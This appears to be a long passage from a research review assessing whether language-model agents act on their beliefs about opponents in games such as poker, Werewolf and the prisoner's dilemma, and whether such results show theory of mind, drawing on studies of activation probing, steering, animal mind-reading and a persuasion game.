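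In a further test, Llama 3 70B was told the opponent's actual next move, so it had nothing to predict. The table shows how far it fell short, compared with 1.0 for random play.

| What the prompt contained | Points short per round |
|---|---|
| The opponent's next move | 0.24 |
| The same, with an instruction to maximise points | 0.15 |
| The same instruction, without the history of play | 1.28 |
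| The same instruction, without the payoffs | 0.10 |

A simple program that learned by trial and error, with no access to the payoffs, fell 0.08 short. Llama 3 did nearly as well without the payoffs but worse than random without the history. It was probably repeating whatever had won in earlier rounds and could not reliably work out from a list of payoffs that Paper beats Rock. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, removing the history cut the shortfall from 0.77 to 0.21.

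A small reasoning model from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, showed the reverse pattern, playing much better than its stated beliefs would have allowed. Against an opponent that always made the same move, it fell only 0.07 short, although it predicted that move correctly just 64% of the time. If it had played the best reply to each of its predictions, it would have fallen 0.54 short. One explanation is that the separate question about the opponent failed to elicit the belief the model acted on. A low score on the best-reply test can therefore come from a bad measure of the belief as well as from a bad choice of move.

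The agent did less well against partners that reacted to its play. In a prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat-style partner, it predicted 89% of the moves but fell 4.8 points a round short, compared with 0.25 for the trial-and-error program. To do well against such a partner, the agent has to work out how its own move will affect later rounds, as well as predict the partner's next move.

### Best replies to decoded beliefs

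Sobotka and colleagues ran the best-reply test on three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The opponent chose A with a fixed probability, and the model saw the payoffs and up to 30 rounds of play. They asked each model for its belief and also trained a linear classifier to decode the opponent's strategy from the model's activations just before it chose. Across 1,000 games, they compared the payoff from the model's own play with the payoff from best replies to the decoded belief.

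The best replies would have earned higher payoffs in about 95% of games. This figure is high partly because the scoring used the probability that the model gave to each action. A model that put 97% on the right action would still gain a little from moving to 100%, so that game would count as a failure.

The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered 34% of the distance between random choice and the best possible play. Best replies to the decoded belief would have covered 96% of the remaining distance. Best replies to the models' stated beliefs also scored higher than the models' own play, so the result doesn't depend on the decoding.

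In this game, the information the model failed to use was little more than a tally of past play. A linear predictor that Sobotka and colleagues trained on the raw record of play estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the one they trained on activations. They also drew the payoffs at random, so about half of the games should have had a dominant action. Some of the lost points must come from those games, where the model needed no belief about the opponent, and those losses reflect a failure to compare payoffs rather than a failure to act on a belief.

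The letters used to label the actions caused some of the failures to play the best reply. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was. It still favoured the letter A when the experimenters listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' play considerably, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

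A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, did much better. Best replies to its stated beliefs would have improved on its play in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that greater complexity reopens the gap between beliefs and actions. Part of the rise occurs because fewer three-action games have a dominant action. With random payoffs and three actions for each player, only one game in nine has one, so the share of games in which the best action depends on what the other player does rises from 50% to 89%. If all the failures came in those games, the failure rate there would be about 17% with two actions and 32% with three. The gap still widens, but by less than in the overall figures.

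A model can also reply well without holding the belief that would justify its reply. In one set of games, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and the model had to work out which. These were the games in which the type was hardest to decode from the models' activations. Yet Llama chose the best reply to the true type 94% of the time, more often than in easier versions where the prompt listed each type's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without identifying the type.

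### Asking for a prediction first

If models have useful beliefs but don't use them, an obvious remedy is to have them state a prediction before they move. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee benefits from shirking only if the employer doesn't inspect. Each model played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would influence the employee.

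| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, prediction first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | At chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |

People averaged about 27, and GPT-5, which reasons before answering by default, averaged 26.6 with the ordinary prompt. Predicting first helped all three models a great deal, but only one of them predicted better than a coin flip, so accurate predictions can't fully explain the improvement.

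The models' choices suggest another explanation. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%. An employer that learns from experience will soon inspect an employee who nearly always shirks. When the models had to predict first, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds and switched far more often between working and shirking. This switching would make them harder to exploit even if their predictions were worthless. Across the eight groups of players, including the people, those that switched more also earned more (a correlation of 0.74). An experimenter could test this explanation by putting random predictions in the prompt. If payoffs rise just as much, the content of the predictions isn't what helps.

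It is also unclear whether the model or software made the final choice. Sohail and colleagues write in their methods that the model predicts and then chooses, but in their diagram of the design the prediction is "used to select the corresponding rational choice". If software did the selecting, the experiment shows what a program can earn using the model's predictions, but doesn't test whether the model would act on them.

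The benefit was smaller in the second game, Rock, Paper, Scissors, played against programs that each reasoned at one of three depths. Asking DeepSeek for a prediction did not change its average score, but its results declined less against the programs that reasoned more deeply. GPT-5 outperformed the human participants against every program and did best against the most sophisticated ones.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted a model of reasoning to the players' choices, to infer how deeply each player thought its opponent was reasoning. By the last round, the beliefs inferred from GPT-5's choices gave more weight to the correct depth than those inferred from people's, at all three depths. The comparison is somewhat selective because it covers only the players whose choices fitted the deepest level of reasoning, 174 of the 188 GPT-5 players but only 80 of the 184 people. GPT-5 also had the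 last ten rounds in its prompt, while people had to remember them.

The share of rounds in which a player adapted correctly correlated weakly with its score (0.18 for DeepSeek, 0.16 for people and 0.12 for GPT-5), and none of these correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Under another way of counting correct rounds, GPT-5's correlation was slightly negative. Inferring a player's beliefs from its moves also can't show that those beliefs guided the moves.

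### Changing the belief

An intervention avoids that problem. Suppose an agent's notes put the chance that an opponent folds to a bet on the river at 30%, and the experimenter changes the figure to 70%. An agent that uses its notes should now bluff more. The experimenter should write down that prediction in advance, and poker strategy should clearly support it. Changing the notes to say that the opponent is "more aggressive" would be a poor test, because the right response may be to call more often (if the opponent bluffs a lot) or to fold more often (if the opponent usually raises with strong hands).

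The experimenter also needs the rerun baseline. If an agent picks move i with probability pᵢ, two runs of an identical prompt will produce different moves with probability

1 − Σpᵢ².

An agent that raises 85% of the time and folds the other 15% will disagree with itself in 25.5% of such pairs.

Comparing this baseline with the share of moves that change after the edit can mislead. Suppose the new belief makes the agent raise 95% of the time. A run with the new belief then differs from a run with the old one only 18.5% of the time. The belief has had a real effect, but fewer moves changed than in the plain reruns because the agent now raises more consistently.

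A better test is to run the same decision many times with the belief set high and many times with it set low, then compare how often the agent makes each move, such as a raise. With fifty runs at each setting, a gap of 10 percentage points at a single decision could easily be chance, so the test will detect only large effects. Averaging over a few hundred decisions makes it much more sensitive.

### The TriEx intervention

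Wang and colleagues ran an intervention of this kind on their poker agents. They took recorded decisions, changed one score in the agent's profile of an opponent, and ran the decision again. For a score p, the new score was

σ(ln(p / (1 − p)) ± 2.5),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This is a big change. A score of 0.5 goes up to 0.92 or down to 0.08.

About 26% of actions changed when the researchers shifted aggressiveness, and about 27% when they shifted risk tolerance. They report that 89% and 88% of the results, respectively, were in the expected direction, and conclude that the agents' decisions depend on their beliefs about opponents.

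For aggressiveness, they also reran the decisions with the profile unchanged, 50 times for each model and direction. When they lowered the score for DeepSeek-V3.2, 28.2% of its actions differed from the originals, compared with 28.4% when they left the profile unchanged. The table averages the change rates over the two directions, and its last two columns show the change in the share of raises, in percentage points.

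| Model | Actions changed, same profile | Actions changed, score shifted | Raises, score up | Raises, score down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.1% | 28.2% | +0.98 | −0.77 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 15.4% | 15.3% | +0.65 | −0.94 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.6% | 22.8% | −2.20 | +0.99 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 25.5% | 26.5% | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 28.6% | 31.6% | −0.08 | −0.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 27.3% | +4.15 | +3.84 |

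Only Llama-4-Maverick changed noticeably more often with the shifted score, by three percentage points. For the other models, just rerunning the prompt would have produced nearly all of the 26%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates are similar. They reply that changes on a rerun have no expected direction, while changes after an intervention follow its sign. This is a good reply in principle, since a belief can redirect an agent's moves without making it change them more often. But it means that the case for the intervention depends entirely on the direction of the changes.

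The raise rates give it little support. Qwen3-32B raised about four percentage points more often after the shift whether its opponent's score had gone up or down, so something other than the score must have caused most of the increase. Grok-3-Mini and Llama-4-Maverick raised slightly less often in both cases. GPT-4.1-mini moved in the opposite direction to DeepSeek and Gemini. The effect of the score is the gap between the last two columns, which averages 0.2 points over the six models. The same calculation for risk tolerance gives 0.1 points.

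One row of the published results contains an error. For GPT-4.1-mini with the score raised, the changes in folds, calls and raises should sum to zero, but they sum to 3.4 points. The same row lists a change rate of 0.0016, while the rerun analysis gives 0.2243. A change of 0.0016 in calls would make the sum zero, so that figure is probably in the wrong column. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the average gap for aggressiveness is 0.9 points, which is still small for such a large shift in the score.

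The consistency measure must count most or all unchanged actions as consistent, which is how it can reach 89% even though the raises barely moved. DeepSeek's four published rates for risk tolerance all fit a total of 284 decisions. With the score raised, 72 actions changed (0.2535) and 258 decisions counted as consistent (0.9085). No whole number of successes out of 72 gives 0.9085, so the measure can't cover only the changed actions.

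If the count includes all 212, 46 of the 72 changed actions (64%) went the expected way. The same calculation works for the other five models. Across both directions, 531 of 929 changed actions (57%) went the expected way.

An agent that changed 27% of its actions, each in a random direction, would score about 0.87 on this measure, close to the reported 0.88. For aggressiveness, random changes would also score 0.87, compared with a reported 0.89. So high consistency mostly reflects how many actions stayed the same. For risk tolerance, Gemini changed its actions least and has the highest consistency, while Llama-4-Maverick changed them most and has the lowest. Wang and colleagues could check whether the score reflects anything else by computing it for the reruns with unchanged profiles.

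The baseline is also flawed because some condition other than the profile probably changed between the games and the reruns. GPT-4.1-mini's reruns with the original profile differed from its decisions in the games 22.6% of the time, even though the profile was the same, but they differed from its reruns with the shifted profile only 17.7% of the time. Comparing two reruns with the original profile would give a cleaner baseline.

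The agents may still have taken their opponents into account. Each profile also includes a short written summary of the opponent's style, and the intervention didn't change any of the wording. If the summary was in the decision prompt, an agent might have seen a score of 0.92 for aggressiveness next to a description of a passive player and relied on the description. The prompt also included an estimate of the agent's chance of winning the hand, which may have determined most decisions. But the evidence that the numerical profiles influence play is weak, and the change rates suggest much of an effect only for Llama-4-Maverick.

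### Editing activations and reasoning

Experimenters with access to a model's activations can try to change a belief without changing the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues took the direction that their classifier used to decode the opponent's strategy and added it to the model's activations, which is called steering. They then checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it plays when the opponent really has that strategy. It did in around 70% of trials in the two-action games, where chance is 50%. In a simplified poker game, steering gpt-oss 20B towards the belief that its opponent held a high card worked only about half the time.

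The 70% is evidence that the decoded information has some causal influence. The failures are harder to interpret because the edit may have missed the representation the model uses or disturbed something else.

Changing the text of a model's reasoning seems to affect its actions more than editing its activations does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss 20B in a small maze where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. There is no opponent, so the beliefs concern the model's own position and whether it has the key. When they transplanted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's action tended to follow the transplanted text. Editing its activations gave only limited control.

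They also measured the gap between belief and action directly, over 3,194 decisions. They decoded the model's belief about its situation from its activations and inferred from its past choices how much it valued each situation. The gap is the value lost by taking the chosen action when another would have been better under the decoded belief:

gap = max over a′ of E[value after a′] − E[value after the chosen action].

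It averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. The improvement didn't come from a clearer representation of the maze. On situations held out from training, the classifier identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without improving the beliefs. That may be right, but they estimated the agents' values separately before and after reasoning, from the same actions they were trying to explain. The estimates from before reasoning predicted only 29% of new actions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, while those from after reasoning predicted 45%. Actions look more sensible when the inferred values fit them better, so part of the fall in the gap may come from better estimates.

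A few failures can be identified without such estimates. In three cases examined, the model walked into a wall even though it had correctly said, in answer to a separate question, that the way was blocked.

They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice, to see when the model settled on its action. The median decision was settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model explicitly committed to an action in the text, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. If poker agents behave the same way, a belief that appears late in the reasoning may come after the choice it seems to justify. To test whether a belief guides a move, an experimenter should edit the belief before the reasoning begins.

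### When a weak belief should not decide the move

Some beliefs are too uncertain to act on, although acting on a belief has counted as success so far. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Werewolf, a game similar to Mafia. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves, and some of the others have special powers, such as the witch, who can poison a player at night. A separate program tracked the game's events and estimated the probability that each player held each role.

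In 200 pairs of matched games, the villagers' side won 20.5% of the time without these estimates and 39.0% when the agents could see them. The witch also poisoned fewer allies. But the agents' actions matched the recommendations based on the estimates only about 21% of the time, so the extra wins may not have come from following them. The villagers' side also gained more when only the werewolves had the estimates than when only the villagers did. Gao and colleagues therefore leave open what caused the increase in wins.

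The estimates came from outside the agent, so the low match rate doesn't show a gap between an agent's own belief and its action. An agent that disagreed with the estimates might have been following a different belief of its own. Gao and colleagues also tried forcing agents to use the estimates, but rejected this policy as unreliable. They argue that it is worth examining why an agent ignores a sharp estimate, but that forcing it to follow a flat one can do harm.

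The witch's decision shows why. Suppose that poisoning a werewolf is worth G to the villagers and poisoning an ally costs them C. If the target is a werewolf with probability p, poisoning is worthwhile only when

p > C / (G + C).

If poisoning an ally hurts the witch's team as much as poisoning a werewolf helps it, the witch needs to be more than 50% sure that a player is a werewolf before using the poison. If it hurts twice as much, the witch needs to be more than 67% sure. With three werewolves among the eight other players, a player the witch knows nothing about has a 37.5% chance of being one. A top suspect at 45% is above that average but still more likely to be an ally, so the best response to that belief is to keep the poison.

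A vote is different, because the group will usually eliminate somebody. If the agent has no other evidence, even a small lead is a reason to vote for the top suspect. But almost any other evidence, such as a contradiction in what another player has said, should outweigh a lead of 39% to 38%. A lead that small may also be noise, like many of the changes of top suspect in MafiaScope.

An agent can be confident and wrong, as with the overconfident captures in Joshi's chess games. An analyst who suspects that an agent's probabilities are too extreme can adjust them to match how often such forecasts have come true, then work out the best reply. For example, if only half of the players the agent rates as 80% likely to be werewolves turn out to be werewolves, a witch who needs to be 67% sure should leave them alone.

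For the same reason, the expected value an agent gives up is a better score than how often it targets its top suspect. If a witch thinks her top suspect is 45% likely to be a werewolf, and poisoning a non-werewolf does as much harm as poisoning a werewolf does good, she gives up nothing by holding back the poison and a tenth of the value of a werewolf's death by using it.

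## What a good match shows about theory of mind

An agent could judge its opponents correctly, and act on those judgements, without ever considering what they think. The argument that a good match reveals theory of mind has three premises:

1. The agent's beliefs about a player match how that player acts.
2. They match because the agent has built a model of that player.
3. Building a model of a player involves attributing mental states to that player.

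The first premise is doubtful for some agents. In Lin and Hou's experiment, labels such as "aggressive" were directionally correct only 55.4% of the time. But even a near-perfect match would not show that the other two premises are true.

### A match without a model of the player

An agent's beliefs may match how other players act because the agent copied those beliefs from statistics it was given, as was possible in TriEx. In that case, the software that produced the statistics did most of the modelling.

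The agent may also have relied on stereotypes. Poker books and forums describe a few stock player types, such as the maniac and the calling station, and a language model's training data presumably includes a lot about them. After two wild raises, the agent can label a player a maniac and also give that player high scores for bluffing and risk tolerance. Those scores would fit the TriEx programs, because Wang and colleagues based the programs on the same player types.

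An experimenter can test for this by writing a program that breaks the stereotype, for example one that raises with almost any hand before the flop but never bets a weak hand after it. An agent that depends on the stereotype will keep expecting the program to bluff after the flop. People also judge strangers by type, so using a stereotype doesn't rule out having a model of the player. But it does mean the agent has recognised a kind of player and may know little about this one.

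A single general impression of each player could also produce the match, which is what Campbell and Fiske's check is meant to detect.

An agent that passes all these tests has learned something about individual players, but perhaps only how they behave. The simpler of the two fruit-hiding algorithms described at the start predicted an ape's choices from a tally, without attributing beliefs to the ape. The TriEx profile also has no entry for what the opponent knows or believes, so even perfect scores would mostly show that the agent had learned the opponent's habits.

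### Mind-reading or behaviour-reading?

Psychologists have argued about the third premise since 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, it was clear by 1997 that apes could use behavioural cues to predict what others would do, but researchers disputed whether apes understood the mental states behind the behaviour.

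*On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes a typical experiment. A low-ranking chimpanzee sees where food is hidden, and is more willing to go for it if a dominant chimpanzee didn't see it being hidden. Two explanations predict this choice. The low-ranking chimpanzee may reason that the dominant one doesn't know about the food, or it may have learned that dominant chimpanzees don't go for food that they weren't facing.

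The sceptics Penn and Povinelli pressed this objection in 2007. Halina (2015) reports in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* that they define a mind-reader as one that produces and uses an internal variable carrying information about another's cognitive state. An animal can't observe that state directly, so it has to compute the variable from what it can observe. Penn and Povinelli object that the experiments can't rule out the possibility that the animal reasons from observable regularities alone, without computing the variable.

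The philosopher Robert Lurz generalised the objection, which is known as the "logical problem". *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* quotes him as writing that every mind-reading hypothesis has "a complementary behavior-reading hypothesis". In *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, Buckner describes Lurz's method for constructing one, which is to take the mental state that the animal supposedly attributes, find the cues by which the animal must have recognised that state, and replace the state with the cues.

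In poker, too, an explanation that cites a belief can be replaced with one that cites only observable events. "He'll fold because he believes he's beaten" becomes "He'll fold because he checked and I made a large bet when the third heart appeared." Any cues that let an agent infer the belief could also let it predict the fold directly, so a long record of accurate forecasts can't show on its own whether the agent infers beliefs.

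Although sceptics often add that behaviour-reading is the simpler explanation, mind-reading can need fewer links when there are many cues and many responses. *Snipping or Editing?* presents the philosopher Elliott Sober's version of the sceptics' point, in which a mind-reader goes from beliefs about another's behaviour to beliefs about its mind and then acts, while a behaviour-reader skips the middle step. Suppose an animal knows four signs that a rival can't see some food and has three ways to take advantage. Linking each sign directly to each response takes twelve rules. If all four signs lead to one internal state, "can't see", and that state leads to all three responses, seven links are enough.

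Lurz thought that illusions could solve this problem, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mindreading Animals*. In one proposed experiment, a subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant one takes real yellow bananas but ignores fake orange ones. It also learns that a red transparent barrier makes yellow objects look orange, though it never sees a banana behind one. In the test, a real banana lies behind a red barrier. A chimpanzee that understands how the banana looks to its rival should expect the rival to ignore it.

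Buckner applied Lurz's recipe to Lurz's own design. A behaviour-reader could learn to treat yellow objects behind red barriers like orange objects in plain view, and would then make the same prediction as a mind-reader. Buckner thinks the disagreement is really about what counts as representing something. We recognise cows by how they look, sound and smell, so a horse in a good enough costume would fool us. We still say we have a concept of cows, and not just of cow-like looks, sounds and smells. Better experiments won't end the dispute until researchers agree on when an animal represents a mental state.

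Halina replies that the logical problem applies to every theoretical claim in science. By the same reasoning, a doctor could replace "infected with a virus" with a list of symptoms and test results. Halina defends the usual practice in animal research, which combines two methods. Researchers change whether another animal can see the food and check that the subject's behaviour changes. Then they keep the food out of the other animal's sight but vary the cues, so that it faces away, closes its eyes or sits behind an opaque barrier. If the subject treats all these cases alike, that suggests it is responding to the only thing they have in common, which is that the other animal can't see.

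Chimpanzees failed this test in experiments by Povinelli and Eddy in 1996, but passed it in later experiments that used other methods. A sceptic can still explain a pass as behaviour-reading, but must add another rule for each new cue.

Language models need a stricter test, because their training text probably covers every familiar sign that somebody can or can't see something. One option is to use a cue that the subject can interpret only from its own experience. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a test of this kind, which the dogs failed. For a language model, the experimenter could invent a rule about who learns what, so that the model hasn't read about how people behave under it.

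The behaviour-reading explanation needs evidence too. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models play a stag hunt. Each player chooses either a safe option worth 2 points or a joint hunt, which is worth 4 points if enough players join and nothing otherwise. Liu and colleagues compared the models' choices with three rules that use public reports to estimate how likely the others are to join. All three rules matched the choices about equally often, so the match can't show which rule the models followed, if any. Liu and colleagues caution that the match doesn't show that the agents hold such an estimate at all.

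### Is reliable prediction and use enough?

Riemer and colleagues avoid the dispute because they define theory of mind by the problem it solves. They say an agent has functional theory of mind if it adapts well to its partners, whether or not it contains an explicit model of anyone's mind. They argue that requiring such a model would make sense only if some behaviour were impossible without one. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, methods with and without explicit models can in principle produce the same behaviour.

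This is a sensible definition for someone who wants to know how well an agent will play. But two methods that can in principle produce the same behaviour may generalise differently from limited experience. A huge table of right replies would match any player in the situations it listed but would be useless in a new one, where an agent that tracks what its opponents know could cope. The functional definition is therefore convincing only if "reliable" covers unfamiliar situations, and testing for that requires much the same tests as Halina's.

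Researchers can also specify which sense of theory of mind they mean. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Call and Tomasello, who concluded that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, but perhaps not in the narrower sense of understanding false beliefs. AI researchers have not agreed on a sense. In *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a workshop's editors describe a "ravine" between scientific and engineering views of what theory of mind is, and they leave open whether good performance is sufficient.

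### The test case: *Readable Minds*

Lin and Hou claim that behaviour resembling theory of mind emerged in their poker agents during play. Their main evidence is the agents' notes, which they coded on six levels:

| Level | What the note contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about a particular opponent | None |
| 1 | A frequency | He folds 30% of the time |
| 2 | A trait | He is aggressive |
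| 3 | A conditional prediction | If he bets the flop and checks the turn, he is probably weak |
| 4 | A plan based on the opponent | Raise with many hands, because he folds under pressure |
| 5 | The opponent's view of the agent | He has adapted to my re-raises, so I should call more |

Agents that could keep notes typically reached level 2 within seven hands and level 3 by hands 8 to 15. Many reached level 5 by hands 14 to 20. All ten sessions without notes scored 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. Poker advice in the prompt made almost no difference to the levels.

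The published averages are hard to reconcile with this account. The average maximum level is 3.0 for sessions with notes and advice and 2.8 for those with notes alone, even though individual agents often reached level 5. The averages for individual agents are 3.3 and 3.5, which are higher than the reported maximums.

A more serious problem is that the zeros follow from the design. Lin and Hou told the memoryless agents not to create or open any files, and later confirmed that none had left notes. The coding covered saved notes, so an agent that worked out an opponent's habits during play but couldn't save them would still score 0. Lin and Hou reply that these agents had equivalent information about the game and developed no opponent models, but the absence of notes can't show that they developed none. A fairer comparison would ask copies of both kinds of agent the same questions about their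 opponents after, say, twenty hands.

The results for bluffing have the same weakness. Bluffs that Lin and Hou judged to rest on a model of the opponent occurred in 18.2% of hands with notes and advice, 11.6% with notes alone, and 0% without notes. A bluff counted only if the agent made it because its model of the opponent predicted a fold, and agents without notes had no recorded model to cite. Ordinary bluffs occurred in all four conditions.

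The coding also depends on wording. Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that played, coded the notes. GPT-4o gave the same level to 79.5% of a sample of 127, and all the disagreements were between neighbouring levels. This shows that two models can recognise a level 5 sentence, but not that the sentence is true or that the agent used it. Poker writing is full of remarks about what opponents think, so a language model could produce one as a figure of speech. Each set of notes received the highest level it reached for any opponent, so longer notes had more chances to score highly, which may account for some of the progress over time.

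Lin and Hou could check the level 5 notes with data they already have, because all three players at these tables kept notes. If one agent writes that Doyle thinks that agent is tight, Doyle's own notes may show whether Doyle wrote anything similar. If such claims match the named player's notes no better than the third player's, they are probably generic poker talk.

Using three copies of one model causes a further difficulty, because an agent could predict its opponents by considering what it would do itself. This might work well against copies and badly against other players.

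Some of the evidence comes from how the agents played. Agents with notes and advice followed a standard chart of starting hands 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents with advice alone. Lin and Hou interpret the departures from the chart as attempts to exploit particular opponents. But they also say the chart is too cautious for three-player games, so some departures may have been good play against any opponent.

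In the same study, an agent's play against an opponent shifted about twice as much after its first label for that opponent as memoryless agents' play did at arbitrary points (0.51 against 0.27 on a combined measure), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). If a label appears within seven hands, the period before it is very short, and rates calculated from so few hands vary widely. Comparing both groups of agents at the same hand number would remove this problem.

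The gap between the richest and poorest player was also larger with notes and advice (45,246 chips compared with 22,535), but the difference was again not significant (p = 0.15). Three players who start with 10,000 chips each have only 30,000 between them, so for the gap to reach 45,246, either players could buy more chips or the figures are wrong.

Lin and Hou acknowledge many of their study's limits. They tested one family of models with no human comparison, ran five sessions per condition, used language models as coders, and gave the two groups different instructions about files. They suggest asking agents to reflect without letting them save the result, and seating different models together.

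They also argue that three findings matter "regardless of the underlying mechanism": the behaviour emerged without prompting, it depended on memory and not on the model's size or training data, and it changed play and outcomes. It's reasonable to set the mechanism aside for practical purposes, but each finding needs better support. The agents without poker advice had instructions to "track opponents", which is a prompt to model them. The experiment used one model throughout, so it can't show that size and training data don't matter. The evidence that the notes changed play and outcomes is the weak evidence just described. The experiment does show that agents with a notebook will fill it with increasingly elaborate descriptions of their opponents.

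### Tests that separate the explanations

To test for theory of mind, the experimenter needs opponents whose play depends on their information or goals. These opponents can still be programs. A fixed-strategy maniac is coded to raise with weak cards and has no beliefs about the agent, so a tally of its past actions is the right way to predict it.

Suppose two players have each folded to 60% of large bets on the river. The agent has a weak hand and is considering a bluff of 100 chips to win a pot of 100. It then learns that one of the two has seen its cards. Against the other player, the bluff gains 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips on average. Against the informed player, it will probably lose 100, but a tally of past folds forecasts the same 60% chance of folding for both.

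The agent may only know a rule that people who have seen your cards don't fall for bluffs, so the experimenter should apply Halina's method and vary how the player found out. The dealer could expose a card, a friend could pass on a message, or an invented token could entitle its holder to look. The experimenter should also include near misses, such as a player who saw the agent's cards from the previous hand. An agent that tracks what the player knows should change its forecast in all of the first cases and in none of the near misses. A similar test for goals could offer one player a prize only for finishing first and the other a prize for avoiding last place.

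To create a false belief, the software shows the opponent an ace on the river, which gives him a pair of aces. It then replaces the ace with a two and tells only the agent, which can see the opponent's cards for this test. An agent forecasting from the real cards would predict a check, while one forecasting from what the opponent believes would predict a bet. This resembles a classic test for children, in which a character looks for a marble where she left it, although somebody has moved it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a child could pass by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them. Language models have also read many versions of the story. Here too, the experimenter should vary the reason for the mistake.

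An agent needs only a short memory to adapt quickly when an opponent changes strategy. If an opponent raises on 20 of its first 100 decisions and then on 12 of the next 20, a tally of the whole record gives a raise rate of 27%, while a tally of the last 20 decisions gives 60%. It's more informative to give the opponent a reason to change, such as a new prize for the largest stack, and to ask the agent for a forecast before the opponent has responded.

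An agent can also show that it understands another's beliefs by changing them to get a particular result. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a persuasion game to test this.

### Persuasion as a test

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. Revealing the right two will make the target choose the persuader's proposal, but revealing all four will make it choose a different one, so the persuader has to reveal some facts and withhold others. The target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal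 given what it knew.

In the "revealed" condition, persuaders could see what the target knew and valued. In the "hidden" condition, they had to ask. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ],

which is never more than 7.5%. The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both of the useful ones.

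| Persuader | Success, states hidden | Success, states revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 18% or 10% | 78% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

The first study tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that newer models have long surpassed. Its hidden score is uncertain because the reported differences conflict. It scored 11 points below people, which implies 18%, but 68 points below its own revealed score, which implies 10%. The test statistic for the comparison with people fits 18% better. Under either estimate, people did better than the model when they had to find out what the target thought, and the model did far better when it already had that information.

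The 2026 study found the same pattern with o3, a stronger model from April 2025, though it reused the first study's human results. In the hidden condition, o3 asked fewer questions per game than people did (4.7 versus 6.1) and revealed more facts (5.3 versus 2.5). Revealing five facts at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so o3's 6% success rate is roughly what it would have scored by ignoring the target's answers.

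Moore and colleagues suggest that people use a causal understanding of how beliefs and desires produce choices, while o3 relies on learned associations. They acknowledge other explanations, including trouble with planning over several steps or with a target that behaves unlike a normal conversation partner. The revealed condition also counts somewhat against their account. To succeed there, o3 had to choose facts that would change the target's mind and withhold those that would change it again, which looks like planning with a known mental state. o3 may have lacked the ability to discover that state. Similarly, GPT-5.4 in the hide-and-seek experiment was better at using a correct belief than at forming one.

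The human results are puzzling too. Telling people what the target knew and wanted didn't help them, though it should have if they succeeded by working that out. Perhaps their main difficulty was calculating which facts to reveal.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people. When people played a role with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of them in the hidden condition, compared with 34% for human persuaders. In those games, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions, and the program would have chosen o3's proposal 2% of the time if given the same facts. When people used their own values, o3 persuaded 43% in the hidden condition and 94% in the revealed one, compared with 37% and 54% for human persuaders. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and o3's lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions.

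A model can therefore be very persuasive without showing that it understands its target. People volunteer information and respond to rhetoric that would have no effect on the program, so success against them is weaker evidence of theory of mind than success against a target that responds only to the right facts. Both models are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, so these results don't show what current models can do.

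### What each kind of evidence supports

The table assumes that each result is strong enough to rule out chance.

| Evidence | What one can say | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores match behaviour that the prompt summarised | The agent connects the trait word with the statistic | Copying |
| Scores based on raw hands match later play | The agent has learned how these players tend to act | Stereotypes, one general impression or a tally |
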